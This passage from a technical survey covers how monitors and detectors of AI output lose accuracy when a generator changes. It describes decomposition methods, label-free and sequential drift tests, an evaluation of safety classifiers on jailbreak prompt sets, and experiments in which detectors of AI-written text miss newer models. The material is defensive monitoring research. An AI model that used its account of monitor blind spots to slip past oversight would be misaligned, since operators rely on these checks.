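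| Training data and target | Harder familiar inputs | Changed relation | Unfamiliar inputs | Repair | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia without education, applied to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education | 61% → 70% |
| Only people up to 25, applied to everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people up to 25, applied to everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the data | 69% → 80% |

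The columns for the three parts show lost accuracy in percentage points. The method identified the right kind of shift each time, and the repair it indicated worked. The Maryland result also supports the previous section's argument, since the "changed relation" came from a missing feature and was repaired without new labels from Maryland.

A further experiment, on satellite images, shows how much the split between the two causes depends on the features. Cai and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with one trained using DANN, a method that learns features that make old and new images hard to tell apart. Both lost about 7 points of accuracy on the newer images. With the ordinary classifier's features, the changed relation accounted for −0.04 points of the loss and the two covariate parts for 7.4. With DANN's features, on the same images and labels, the changed relation accounted for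 5.3 points and the covariate parts for only 1.7. An analyst who applied this method to two layers of the same language model could likewise reach opposite conclusions about why a probe failed.

### Averaging over every order

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, deal with the order problem by averaging. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Here the players are the parts of the data distribution that may have changed, and the gain is the change in the model's performance. For a set C of n such parts, the share of part d is

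Attr(d) = (1/n) Σ_T [V(T ∪ {d}) − V(T)] / (number of sets of the same size as T)

where T runs over all sets of parts that leave out d, and V(T) is the change in performance when only the parts in T change. With the mix and the relation as the only two parts, this is the average of the two orders, so the example gives 10.0 points to the mix and 4.5 to the relation. The relation's share is the same as the increase in errors on a mix halfway between the old and new ones, with 45% code. Cai and colleagues get 4.2 because their shared distribution contains slightly less code.

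The Shapley method can divide the data more finely than a split into inputs and labels, but the analyst must supply a causal graph of which variables influence which, and the data alone may not determine that graph. Zhang and colleagues give two data-generating processes in which a linear model's performance changes by exactly the same amount. In one, a shift in the inputs changes the labels, and in the other, a shift in the labels changes the inputs. The correct attribution differs between them, so the analyst has to know how the data arose. For a detector of AI-written text, authorship causes the text, so the natural parts are the share of AI-written texts and the way each kind of author writes.

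In a case study, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care units in the Midwestern US and applied it in the South. They removed some older patients from the training data to create a known shift. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5%, to age.

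They then added data on older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, which improved its performance in the South by 10.8%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 available Southern patients, alone or combined with the original data. A modest amount of labeled data from a new generator might therefore be more useful for choosing which examples to collect from the old generator than for training, at least when the old generator can still produce the missing examples.

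### From averages to variables and subgroups

Knowing that concept drift accounts for most of a drop doesn't tell a developer which inputs to relabel. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh et al., 2024) first divides the drop into broad causes, then estimates how much each variable contributes to each cause. Economists have long used similar calculations, called Oaxaca-Blinder decompositions, to study income differences between groups.

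The method begins with baseline variables W, such as demographics, and other variables Z, such as diagnoses. It replaces the old distribution of W with the new one, then the distribution of Z given W, and finally the relation between these variables and the label Y. In the running example this means changing the mix first. The four ways of doing the calculation give these results, in percentage points:

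| Method | Mix | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first (Feng and colleagues) | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Relation first | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| Average of both orders (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| Shared distribution (Cai and colleagues) | 10.3 | 4.2 |

To find out which variables matter, Feng and colleagues construct hypothetical partial shifts, which involve only some of the variables. They then measure how well each shift reproduces the pattern of performance changes across different kinds of cases. The method does not require a detailed causal graph, but the analyst still has to assume what form a partial shift would take.

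The accuracy drops in the two real datasets had different main causes. A model that predicted whether patients would return to the hospital within 30 days fell from 70% accuracy on patients in general to 53% on patients with heart failure, mainly because of covariate shift. Diagnoses related to drugs and past substance use contributed most, and clinicians confirmed that substance use was a major cause of heart failure at that hospital. Comparing averages would have helped little, because nearly every variable had changed significantly. A model that predicted whether people had public health insurance fell from 84% accuracy in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because of concept drift, and income contributed most.

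Average performance can also hide a serious problem in one part of the data. *"Who experiences large model decay and why?"* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduced SHIFT, a set of hypothesis tests for detecting such problems. The user chooses a minimum subgroup size, for example 5% of the data, and a minimum drop that would matter. SHIFT then tests whether covariate shift caused a drop larger than that minimum in any subgroup of at least the chosen size, and runs a separate test for concept drift. If it finds such a subgroup, further tests check whether a change in just a few variables could explain the drop. SHIFT uses one half of the data to search for a subgroup and the other half to test it, because a subgroup chosen for its bad results will usually look worse than it is on the data used to choose it.

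Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to another readmission model, trained at an academic hospital and moved to a hospital that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits as a possible explanation for both covariate shift and concept drift. The researchers then found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the test for covariate shift was no longer significant. AI monitors could have the same problem if, for instance, an update changes how a company's software divides conversations into messages.

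They also repeated the comparison of Nebraska and Louisiana. This time demographic variables could explain both kinds of shift, whereas the earlier method had ranked income first. The results do not directly contradict each other, because the studies used different models and grouped the variables differently. Still, much the same research team identified different variables for the same two states, so a developer should test a suggested repair before relying on the explanation behind it.

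### The joint-fit test

An analyst can also check whether a single classifier could work for both generators. The analyst trains three classifiers of the same design, one on the old generator's outputs, one on the new generator's outputs and one on equal numbers of both, then compares them on held-out outputs. If the joint classifier does as well on each generator's outputs as the classifier trained on that generator alone, the old and new relations between outputs and labels are compatible.

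Suppose the separately trained classifiers get 12% of old code outputs and 14% of new ones wrong. If a joint classifier had error rates of 12% and 15%, that would show that one monitor can handle both. The frozen monitor's 30% error on new code would then be due to patterns it hadn't learned but that are compatible with the old data. Joint error rates of 18% and 24% would instead mean that the classifier had to trade accuracy on old outputs against accuracy on new ones.

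A classifier may compromise between the two relations because they conflict, meaning that the same features go with different labels, or because it is too simple to learn both at once. The analyst can test this by trying a larger classifier. If the gap closes, the smaller classifier lacked capacity. If the gap closes only when the classifier also receives the name of the generator, the relations conflict.

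In the journal example from the previous section, the best single rule for both generators had error rates that added up to 75%, which is λ. Using the best rule for each generator separately would give error rates of 20% and 45%, a total of 65%. The extra 10 points come from a conflict between the generators' best rules, not from a lack of capacity, because a monitor that reads only whether the phrase is present has just four possible rules.

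In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) point out that many older bounds on a model's error after a shift measured only covariate shift and used a joint-error term such as λ to account for the rest.

*Collaborative Learning with Different Labeling Functions* (2024) describes a similar procedure for more than two data sources. The procedure fits one classifier to a mixture of all the sources and keeps it for the sources where its error is low. It repeats this on the remaining sources until only a few are left, then fits a separate classifier to each. Applying the procedure to a series of model releases could show which of them can share a monitor.

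The joint-fit test can miss concept drift. If the chance that a certain kind of output is harmful rises from 60% to 90%, the best verdict is "harmful" both times, so comparing accuracy alone won't reveal the change. Comparing log loss as well can. A large classifier may also recognize each generator by its style and learn a separate rule for each, in which case it passes the test even if similar content from the two generators gets different labels. Such a classifier may suit someone who wants one monitor for two known generators, but passing the test gives no assurance about a third.

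A related test fits a regression to both datasets, with terms that let each feature's effect differ between them. The features whose effects differ most are not always the ones that most reduce a monitor's accuracy. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, one feature's coefficient fell from 2 to 0.8 and another's fell from 0.4 to −0.4. The regression ranked the first feature higher because its coefficient changed more, but the second explained more of the change in accuracy.

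### What tabular data can and cannot show about text

Most of these methods come from work on tables, where each row is a person and each column a fact about them. Liu and colleagues (2023) found that concept drift is common in such data, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) calls this intuitive because tables often lack relevant variables.

Explanations in terms of variables are also hard to apply to text. A developer can investigate income or the number of emergency visits, but a text embedding represents a passage as a list of numbers that have no individual meaning. SHIFT can still test for the two broad kinds of shift. Singh and colleagues tried this on a classifier of toxic online comments, using embeddings with 768 numbers. Accuracy was 1.3 points lower on comments that mentioned women than on the rest. The test found a subgroup that covariate shift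 had harmed (p = 0.00) but no significant sign of concept drift (p = 0.83).

The high p-value is weak evidence that the relation was stable. In one of the paper's simulations, concept drift affected a small subgroup, and SHIFT detected it in only 56% of trials. The comments also differed in subject, not in who or what wrote them, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of changing the generator.

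Measuring how far each distribution moved is not enough to identify the cause of a failure, even in tabular data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) measures covariate shift, concept drift and label shift separately, but cautions that these measures cannot provide direct evidence that any one of them caused a change in performance. For example, a large covariate shift may have little effect on a monitor that ignores the features that moved most.

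### When the division breaks down

Suppose 10% of a new generator's outputs are transcripts of an AI agent at work, a type the old generator never produced, and the monitor gets half of them wrong. These transcripts contribute 5 points to its error rate. Dividing those points between covariate shift and concept drift would require the monitor's error rate on such transcripts from the old generator, which produced none. Chen and Xia show that the problem lies in the definition as well as the data. For the old generator, P(Y|X) is determined only for inputs that it can produce. The average of P(Y|X) over other inputs can take any value, and so can a measure of concept drift that includes them.

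Cai and colleagues exclude inputs that only one generator produces from the shared distribution and attribute errors on them to unfamiliar inputs. This convention is sensible because the fix is to collect labeled transcripts in any case, but it does not show that the relation between inputs and labels would have been stable. The method cannot be used if the two generators have no inputs in common, because there is then no shared distribution.

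Chen and Xia propose a definition of concept drift that doesn't require identical inputs in the old and new data. They use optimal transport to match old inputs with new ones so that the average distance between matched inputs is small. A small penalty spreads out the matches and makes the solution unique. The average distance plus the penalty measures covariate shift, and the average difference between the label distributions of matched inputs measures concept drift. The analyst can estimate both from samples.

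However, inputs that the method matches can deserve different labels even when the labeling rule is fixed. If reviewers call 20% of code outputs and 60% of agent transcripts harmful, matching transcripts with code will produce a difference of 40 percentage points even though the reviewers never changed their standards. The result also depends on how the analyst measures distance between texts. Chen and Xia tested the method on enzymes and two image datasets, so its behavior on language-model outputs is still unknown.

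Partial overlap also causes problems, because a domain classifier with detailed text embeddings may recognize the generator almost perfectly. If it gives an old output a 99.9% chance of being new, that output gets an importance weight of 999 and can dominate the estimate. SHIFT limits the classifier's probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which prevents larger weights but introduces some bias. Zhang and colleagues also report variance in their weighted estimates. The weights used by Cai and colleagues can't grow in this way, but when the classifier is nearly perfect, their shared distribution depends on a few unusual outputs that could have come from either generator. The changed-relation part then describes those outputs and may not describe typical ones.

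Finally, the changed relation is a residual. It contains every difference in error rates that the recorded features do not explain. Feng and colleagues list measurement errors, altered definitions of the outcome and omitted variables among its possible sources. In the running example, suppose the analyst now separates the code outputs into short scripts and long programs:

| | Share of old outputs | Share of new outputs | Error rate in both periods |
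|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 80% | 30% | 5% |
| Short scripts | 16% | 28% | 15% |
| Long programs | 4% | 42% | 40% |

The overall error rates are still 8% and 22.5%, and the error rate on code is still 20% for the old generator and 30% for the new one. But within each type, the error rate is now the same for both generators. Every method therefore attributes all 14.5 points to the change in mix and none to concept drift, which had seemed to account for between 2 and 7 points.

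With the extra detail, each old long program needs a weight of 42/4, or 10.5, and the effective size of a sample of 1,000 old outputs falls from about 390 to about 200. Adding more features may shrink the residual further, but the two generators will have fewer inputs in common. At the extreme, a full text embedding leaves hardly any difference unmeasured, but there may be almost no overlap in which to compare the relations. The calculation is therefore worth repeating with coarse and fine features, reporting the effective sample size each time.

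## What can be learned before labels arrive

Operators can collect a new generator's outputs on the day people start using it, but reviewers may need weeks to label them. Unlabeled outputs can show that P(X) has changed but cannot confirm that P(Y|X) has stayed the same, so every estimate of a monitor's accuracy made without new labels depends on an assumption about the labels. Even a few labels, or late ones, let operators start checking that assumption.

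### Why inputs alone are not enough

The monitor for harmful outputs in the previous section got 5% of the old generator's prose and 20% of its code wrong. Suppose its operators have a million unlabeled outputs from the new generator, 70% of them code. The monitor's overall error rate could be 15.5%, if its error rates on prose and code haven't changed, or 22.5%, if its error rate on code has risen to 30%.

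The outputs are identical in both worlds, and so are the monitor's scores, because the monitor is frozen. Any estimate of the error rate calculated from the outputs and scores must therefore be the same in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one of them, however many unlabeled outputs are used.

Concept drift can occur while the inputs stay the same. If a company keeps its generator but rewrites its rubric, a comparison of old and new outputs will correctly show no difference, even though many of the monitor's verdicts are now wrong. This limitation doesn't apply when old labels carry over, as when the operators of an activation probe run already labeled prompts through an updated model.

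### What the formal results assume

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this argument in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. An analyst who knows the old joint distribution P(X, Y) and the new input distribution P(X) exactly can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible P(Y|X) for that data. Covariate shift meets this condition, provided that every new input could also have occurred in the old data. Label shift also meets it. But the two assumptions can give different accuracies from the same data, so no single method is right under both.

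Training a classifier for the new data has similar limits. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) consider three assumptions: the old and new inputs are similar, some classifier of the chosen type does well on both, and P(Y|X) is unchanged. They prove that an unchanged P(Y|X) does not guarantee success if either of the other assumptions is missing. The agent transcripts in the previous section show why similar inputs matter, because the old data contain no labeled agent transcripts for a classifier to learn from.

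Ben David and colleagues also show that importance weighting can greatly improve a classifier on one task and badly harm it on another, even when an analyst without new labels cannot tell the two tasks apart.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives an upper bound on a trained classifier's error on new data, which separates what unlabeled inputs can reveal from what they can't:

new error ≤ lowest old error + sampling term + E_old|f_old(X) − f_new(X)| + d_TV(P_old, P_new)

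Here f_old and f_new are the old and new labeling functions, and the sampling term shrinks as the old training set grows. The last term, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two input distributions in the probability of any set of inputs. If X records only whether an output is prose or code, the distance in the running example is 0.5. Unlabeled outputs are enough to calculate this distance, but they provide no information about the difference between f_old and f_new.

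Unlabeled data can reduce the number of labels needed. According to Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, the total amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. In some settings, though, most of that data can be unlabeled new inputs, which are often much easier to obtain.

### Testing whether inputs or scores have changed

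A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data plausibly came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for a single number, such as a monitor's score. It compares the shares of old and new scores that fall below every cutoff, and its statistic is the largest difference. If 70% of old scores but only 45% of new ones are below 0.3, the statistic is at least 0.25.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test can miss changes that matter for a monitor run at a low false-positive rate. If the share of harmless outputs above the threshold rises from 1% to 3%, false alarms triple, but the difference at that threshold is only 2 percentage points. With 1,000 scores in each sample, a KS test at the 5% level needs a difference of about 6 points to detect a change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues,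 2025) recommends the Anderson–Darling test when changes in rare events are critical. For data with many dimensions, such as text embeddings, it lists maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average positions of two samples after a mathematical transformation.

A test on scores ignores input changes that don't affect the monitor's scores, so it raises fewer irrelevant alarms. But it can also miss a new kind of harmful output that gets scores in the usual range. Changed inputs or scores don't necessarily mean lower accuracy, so Dolin and colleagues, who write about clinical prediction models, propose separate tests for changed data and for worse performance. They point out that analysts usually cannot verify that P(Y|X) is unchanged without testing it explicitly. Their test for concept drift uses labels from both periods and assumes that the inputs have not changed, which will rarely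 be true after a switch to a new generator.

### Estimating the new share of each class

If analysts are willing to assume label shift, they can estimate the new class shares from a monitor's verdicts alone. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones. Among the old outputs, 10% were harmful, so the monitor flagged 17% of the total. It now flags 31%. If q is the new share of harmful outputs, then

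0.31 = 0.80q + 0.10(1 − q)

and so q = (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30. The harmful share has tripled. To retrain the monitor for the new shares, developers would give old harmful examples a weight of 0.30/0.10, or 3, and old harmless ones 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends this calculation to any number of classes. The method assumes that the change is label shift, that the old data contain every class in the new data, and that the classifier's predictions distinguish the classes. With two classes, the last condition means only that the true-positive and false-positive rates differ. The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, but the estimates become noisier as those two rates get closer. In the example, an error of 1 percentage point in the flag rate changes the estimate of q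 by about 1.4 points. If the rates were 30% and 20% instead of 80% and 10%, the same error would change it by 10 points.

The same flag rate of 31% has other explanations, as Garg and colleagues' theorem implies:

| Assumption | Share of outputs that are harmful | Monitor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift: the monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates are unchanged | 30% | 87% |
| Covariate shift in the verdict: a flagged output is as likely to be harmful as before, and so is an unflagged one | 16% | 82% |
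| More false alarms: the harmful share and the true-positive rate are unchanged | 10% | 75% |

Unlabeled data can sometimes refute label shift. If label shift holds, the new inputs are a mixture of the old harmful and old harmless inputs, so the monitor's flag rate must be between 10% and 80%. If the monitor flagged only 5% of the new inputs, the formula would give an impossible harmful share of −7%. However, a flag rate inside the range does not prove that label shift holds.

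For detectors of AI-written text, label shift is a reasonable assumption when more authors start to use the same chatbot, but not when a new chatbot writes differently.

### Confidence and disagreement

Analysts can also estimate a monitor's accuracy from its confidence. Garg and colleagues propose a method called Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). If the monitor got 8% of old outputs wrong, the analyst finds the confidence level that 8% of old outputs fall below. If 15% of new outputs fall below the same level, ATC estimates a new error rate of 15%. In tests on image and language datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method works only if the share of outputs below that level still matches the error rate. If a company rewrites its rubric and the outputs stay the same, the estimate stays at 8% whatever the real error rate is.

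Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, use disagreement between classifiers instead. Many different classifiers may fit the old data about equally well. Where they disagree about a new input, the old data don't settle which label is right. Their method, D3M, has three steps:

1. **Train.** Developers train a network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over possible predictions instead of a single prediction.
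2. **Calibrate.** They repeatedly draw samples of held-out old inputs. For each sample, they generate many alternative sets of predictions, compare each with the network's average prediction, and record the highest rate of disagreement.
3. **Deploy.** They calculate the same maximum for a batch of new inputs and raise an alarm if it exceeds, for example, 95% of the recorded values.

D3M needs no new labels, and it doesn't need the old training data after deployment. By design, it should ignore a covariate shift towards inputs on which the classifiers agree. But if the correct labels for familiar inputs change, the classifiers will still agree with each other and will all be wrong.

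Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees under assumptions about the shift and for an idealized version of their method, which searches only among classifiers that perform well on the old data. They found that the practical version also samples classifiers that don't, though it still performed well in their experiments. The experiments used medical records and images, and didn't test a new language model.

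### Leong's test of four safety classifiers

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) applied a KS test to the scores of four classifiers that detect harmful prompts. Two were fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, a small text model, and the other two were larger language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five altered collections, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or published jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety rules). The test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. Leong ran each combination of classifier, collection and window size with 20 random seeds, for a total of 800 runs.

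In 694 runs, or 86.8%, the alarm went off after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream with no change. Leong calls this "control-validated detection". With the smaller window, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average. The test never missed a change entirely. In the other 106 runs, it raised an alarm too early, on the unchanged stream, or both.

Leong stresses that the study measured how well the test detected a constructed change in scores, not lost accuracy. The original prompts were harmless and the altered ones mostly harmful, so a perfect classifier would also have given them very different scores and set off the alarm. Much of the change was therefore in P(Y). The test also raised alarms on a collection in which 200 of the 300 texts contained no harmful passage when the classifiers scored them, because the software had cut every text to 1,000 characters.

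Ordinary variety in harmless prompts also caused false alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate for one DeBERTa classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Operators would need to set the alarm threshold using prompts as varied as those they expect to receive.

Leong also tried to reweight old examples after an alarm, using a domain classifier on the safety classifiers' embeddings. For three of the four safety classifiers, the domain classifier separated old and new examples perfectly. Almost every old example then received the minimum allowed weight of 0.1, so the weights were nearly equal and reweighting changed little. The effective sample size was still 300 out of 300, which looks ideal, so an analyst also needs to check how many weights are at the limit.

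Part of the problem was that each embedding contained 768 to 4,096 numbers, while there were only a few hundred examples. For one safety classifier, Leong randomly split examples from a single source into two groups. The domain classifier told the groups apart with 94% accuracy on its training data but did no better than chance on held-out data.

Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers gave useful weights for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on the jailbreak prompts. Leong measured the benefit by coverage, the share of examples whose true label is in the method's set of plausible labels. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. This is weak evidence that weighting corrects covariate shift, because all the old examples used for calibration were harmless and all the new ones were harmful.

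### Late labels and small random samples

Late labels describe an earlier period. If labeling takes four weeks and a new generator came into use last week, all of today's labels concern the old generator, and the monitor's error rate will look normal.

*Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (Xu and Klabjan, 2020) combines signals that depend on late labels with signals available immediately. Two of its six signals use labels. One is a weighted average of recent error rates, and the other measures how strongly the newly labeled examples would change the model in training. The other four measure how uncertain the predictions are and how unusual the inputs look. Each signal produces a warning when it rises well above its lowest level, and a modified majority vote determines when to retrain the model on the batches collected during the warning period.

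Xu and Klabjan report better results than earlier detectors on their datasets. But if P(Y|X) changes and the inputs don't, the four immediate signals will not change, and operators will have to wait for the labels. The vote also cannot identify the kind of shift. Xu and Klabjan define concept drift as any change in the joint distribution.

Operators can avoid much of the delay if reviewers quickly label a small random sample of recent outputs. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, use such samples to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate. For a single check, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality shows the size of the uncertainty. With n random labels, the true rate is at most

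observed error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

with at least 95% confidence. For 200 labels, the added term is about 8.7 percentage points, so an observed error rate of 15% gives an upper limit of about 24%. With 1,000 labels, the limit would be about 19%. Lamaakal and colleagues use limits that remain valid when operators check repeatedly.

This limit is valid for every kind of shift because the sampling is random, but it doesn't identify the cause. The system also estimates the probabilities of covariate shift and concept drift from input distances, uncertainty and calibration. Lamaakal and colleagues fit those estimates on artificial shifts, so the estimates may be wrong for a real shift that looks different.

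### Sequential tests

When labels arrive one at a time, operators may want to test after each one. Repeating an ordinary test at the 5% level would eventually produce a false alarm even if nothing had changed. Conformal test martingales avoid this by treating the evidence as winnings from a series of bets.

The method gives each labeled example a strangeness score, such as the distance between the monitor's prediction and the label. A new example's p-value is the share of examples, including itself, that are at least as strange, with ties broken at random. If the distribution has not changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

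An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that each new p-value will be small. One simple bet multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average multiplier is 1, and the gambler has no expected gain. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would raise the stake above 100. According to Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches c is at most 1/c. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the test runs.

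*Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) separates changes in how often each label occurs from changes among examples with the same label. One test compares each new example only with earlier examples that have the same label, so changes in label frequency don't affect its p-values. A second test covers changes in the labels. Each test has a stake that grows with the evidence of change, and multiplying the two stakes gives a combined test. On 9,298 images of handwritten digits, the stake in the same-label test grew to about 10¹⁰, mostly in the last 2,007 images. The stake in the label test exceeded 10¹⁸, so changes in how often each digit occurred provided much more evidence.

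Vovk uses "concept shift" for a change in P(X|Y), a definition that suits tasks where the label causes the input. In a detector of AI-written text, his test would not raise an alarm when the share of AI-written submissions increases, but it would when a new generator writes differently. The definition suits reviewers' ratings less well. If a new generator writes more code, the mix of code and prose among harmful outputs may change, and the test could raise an alarm even though reviewers still apply the same rule.

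Starting the test too late can also hide a shift. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows that conformal martingales do not grow if the shift is already present when the data begin, because all the examples come from the same new distribution. When the shift came soon after the start, the test missed an accuracy drop of more than 10% in most runs. Operators who replace a generator should therefore include labeled examples from the old one in the test.

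### How a test can adapt to covariate shift

An ordinary conformal test raises an alarm for any change, including a harmless covariate shift. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test by importance-weighting the old examples. If the weights are correct and P(Y|X) is unchanged, the p-values are again evenly spread, and the gambler, who bets that they are uneven, has no expected gain.

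In the running example, suppose an output counts as strange if the monitor gets it wrong. An unweighted test compares the observed error rate with the old rate of 8%, so it will eventually raise an alarm even if the only change is that the new generator writes more code. WATCH compares the observed rate with the weighted rate from the previous section, 15.5%. If P(Y|X) is unchanged, the two rates match and there is no reason for an alarm. If the monitor also gets worse at judging code, the observed rate is 22.5%. The weights can't account for the extra 7 points, so the stake starts to grow.

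WATCH decides when to adapt by running a second test on the inputs alone. When that test detects a change, a domain classifier starts to estimate the weights. Prinster and colleagues also use the two tests together to diagnose the shift:

| Input test | Weighted test | Diagnosis by Prinster and colleagues | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift | Concept drift that the labels so far are too few to reveal |
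| Alarm | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift | Concept drift as well, or inaccurate weights |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept drift | A covariate shift that the input test missed |

On medical spending data, a mild covariate shift set off the ordinary test but not the weighted one, and the model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. In another experiment on the same data, WATCH detected concept drift after an average of 116 examples, compared with 537 for a method that directly tracked how often the intervals missed the true value. Prinster and colleagues later corrected the general theory by adding a condition on how observations may depend on earlier ones. The condition holds in the covariate-shift setting, so the correction does not affect these results.

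The experiments used tabular data and small images, and the weighted test may work less well on text embeddings. Its p-value includes the new example's own weight. If a domain classifier separates the generators almost perfectly, that weight can be so much larger than the old examples' weights combined that the p-value depends mainly on random tie-breaking. The test would then have little chance of detecting concept drift.

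A new generator will usually change the inputs enough to trigger the input test. If the weighted test also raises an alarm, as it eventually would in the running example, WATCH diagnoses extreme covariate shift, even though the monitor in that example has also become worse at judging code. To detect that decline, the operators need enough labels from both generators to compare the monitor's error rates on similar outputs.

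## Experiments with detectors of AI-written text across model releases

A detector may start missing AI-written text after a new model comes out because the new model writes differently, or because authors have begun to submit different papers or ask for different kinds of help. Several experiments rule out the last two explanations by having many models rewrite the same texts. In the largest, Nakajima and Mizuno used abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) and 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026. One detector caught over 99% of the rewrites by one Meta model but 3.8% of those by the next.

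### What the design isolates

The 4,000 abstracts date from 2009 to 2018, with 1,000 from each of four broad areas of science. Each model condensed an abstract into bullet points and then expanded those into a new abstract, with prompts identical across models. The researchers converted curly quotation marks, long dashes and similar typography into plain characters so that detectors could not rely on how a database stores punctuation.

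The source texts, the prompts and the meaning of the label stay constant, so a drop in the true-positive rate, the share of rewrites caught, must come from how the new model writes. The false-positive rate cannot change, because a frozen detector always gives the same human abstracts the same scores.

The design cannot separate covariate shift from concept drift, because a new generator introduces both. Versions also differ in several ways at once. For example, Muse-Glimmer, the Meta model behind the 3.8% figure, differs from its predecessor in both model family and size. Fixed prompts also leave out much of what real authors do, such as asking only for grammar corrections or editing the result themselves.

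### Four ways to maintain a detector

Nakajima and Mizuno trained each detector on 3,164 human abstracts and one AI rewrite of each, then tested it on rewrites of 791 other abstracts. They repeated this with 10 random splits of the papers and set every threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of human abstracts. The four maintenance scenarios differ only in which of a vendor's model versions produced the training rewrites.

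| Versions in the training data | Real situation | Share of rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| The version being screened | Ideal case | Median 99.9% |
| That version and all earlier ones | Retraining as soon as a model comes out | Median 99.3% |
| Earlier versions only | New model out, detector not yet updated | Above 85% for 18 of 20 versions; 26.6% for GPT-5; 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| The vendor's earliest version only | Detector never updated | From GPT-4 to any version since GPT-5: at most 0.6%; from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.8: 86% |

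A detector that is one release behind usually works. For the 18 versions in the third row, the median catch rate was 95.4%. Catch rates stayed high when Alibaba moved to its Qwen3 architecture (94.7%) and when Meta moved to the mixture-of-experts design of Llama 4 (99.2%), so a new architecture does not by itself defeat a detector. Catch rates dropped at two releases rather than falling steadily as the detectors aged.

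A different threshold would have helped little. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detectors trained on earlier versions caught 57.9% of GPT-5 rewrites but only 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Flagging texts at random at the same rate would have caught 5%. The Meta detector had almost lost the ability to rank Muse-Glimmer rewrites above human abstracts.

The two collapses also occurred with a non-neural classifier and with other prompts. A detector that uses only word frequencies caught 4.4% of GPT-5 rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer rewrites when its training data stopped at the previous version. With two other prompts, which asked for a more academic or a clearer text, detectors one release behind caught 6% to 15% of the two models' rewrites, while detectors trained on text from the two models caught 75% to 95%.

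Nakajima and Mizuno also tested four public detectors without training them on this material, and these performed poorly too. Two of the four need no examples of AI text and rely on how predictable a text is to a language model. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best of the four caught a median of 4.3% of AI-written texts across the 23 versions. The four detectors' median AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.67, so they also ranked the texts poorly.

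### Older versions and other vendors

Detectors trained on a new model can also miss old ones. The three detectors trained on versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4 rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno compared 104 pairs of versions from the same vendor with different release dates. In 47 pairs, the detector trained on the earlier version caught fewer than half of the later version's rewrites. In 41 pairs, the detector trained on the later version caught fewer than half of the earlier version's rewrites. A journal that replaced its training data at each release would therefore often stop catching text from older models, even though authors still use those models and published papers contain their text.

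How well a detector transferred to another model depended more on the model's generation than on its vendor. A detector trained on the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 99.5% of rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, a model of about the same age, while one trained on OpenAI's GPT-4 caught 0.2% of rewrites by the same company's newer GPT-5.4.

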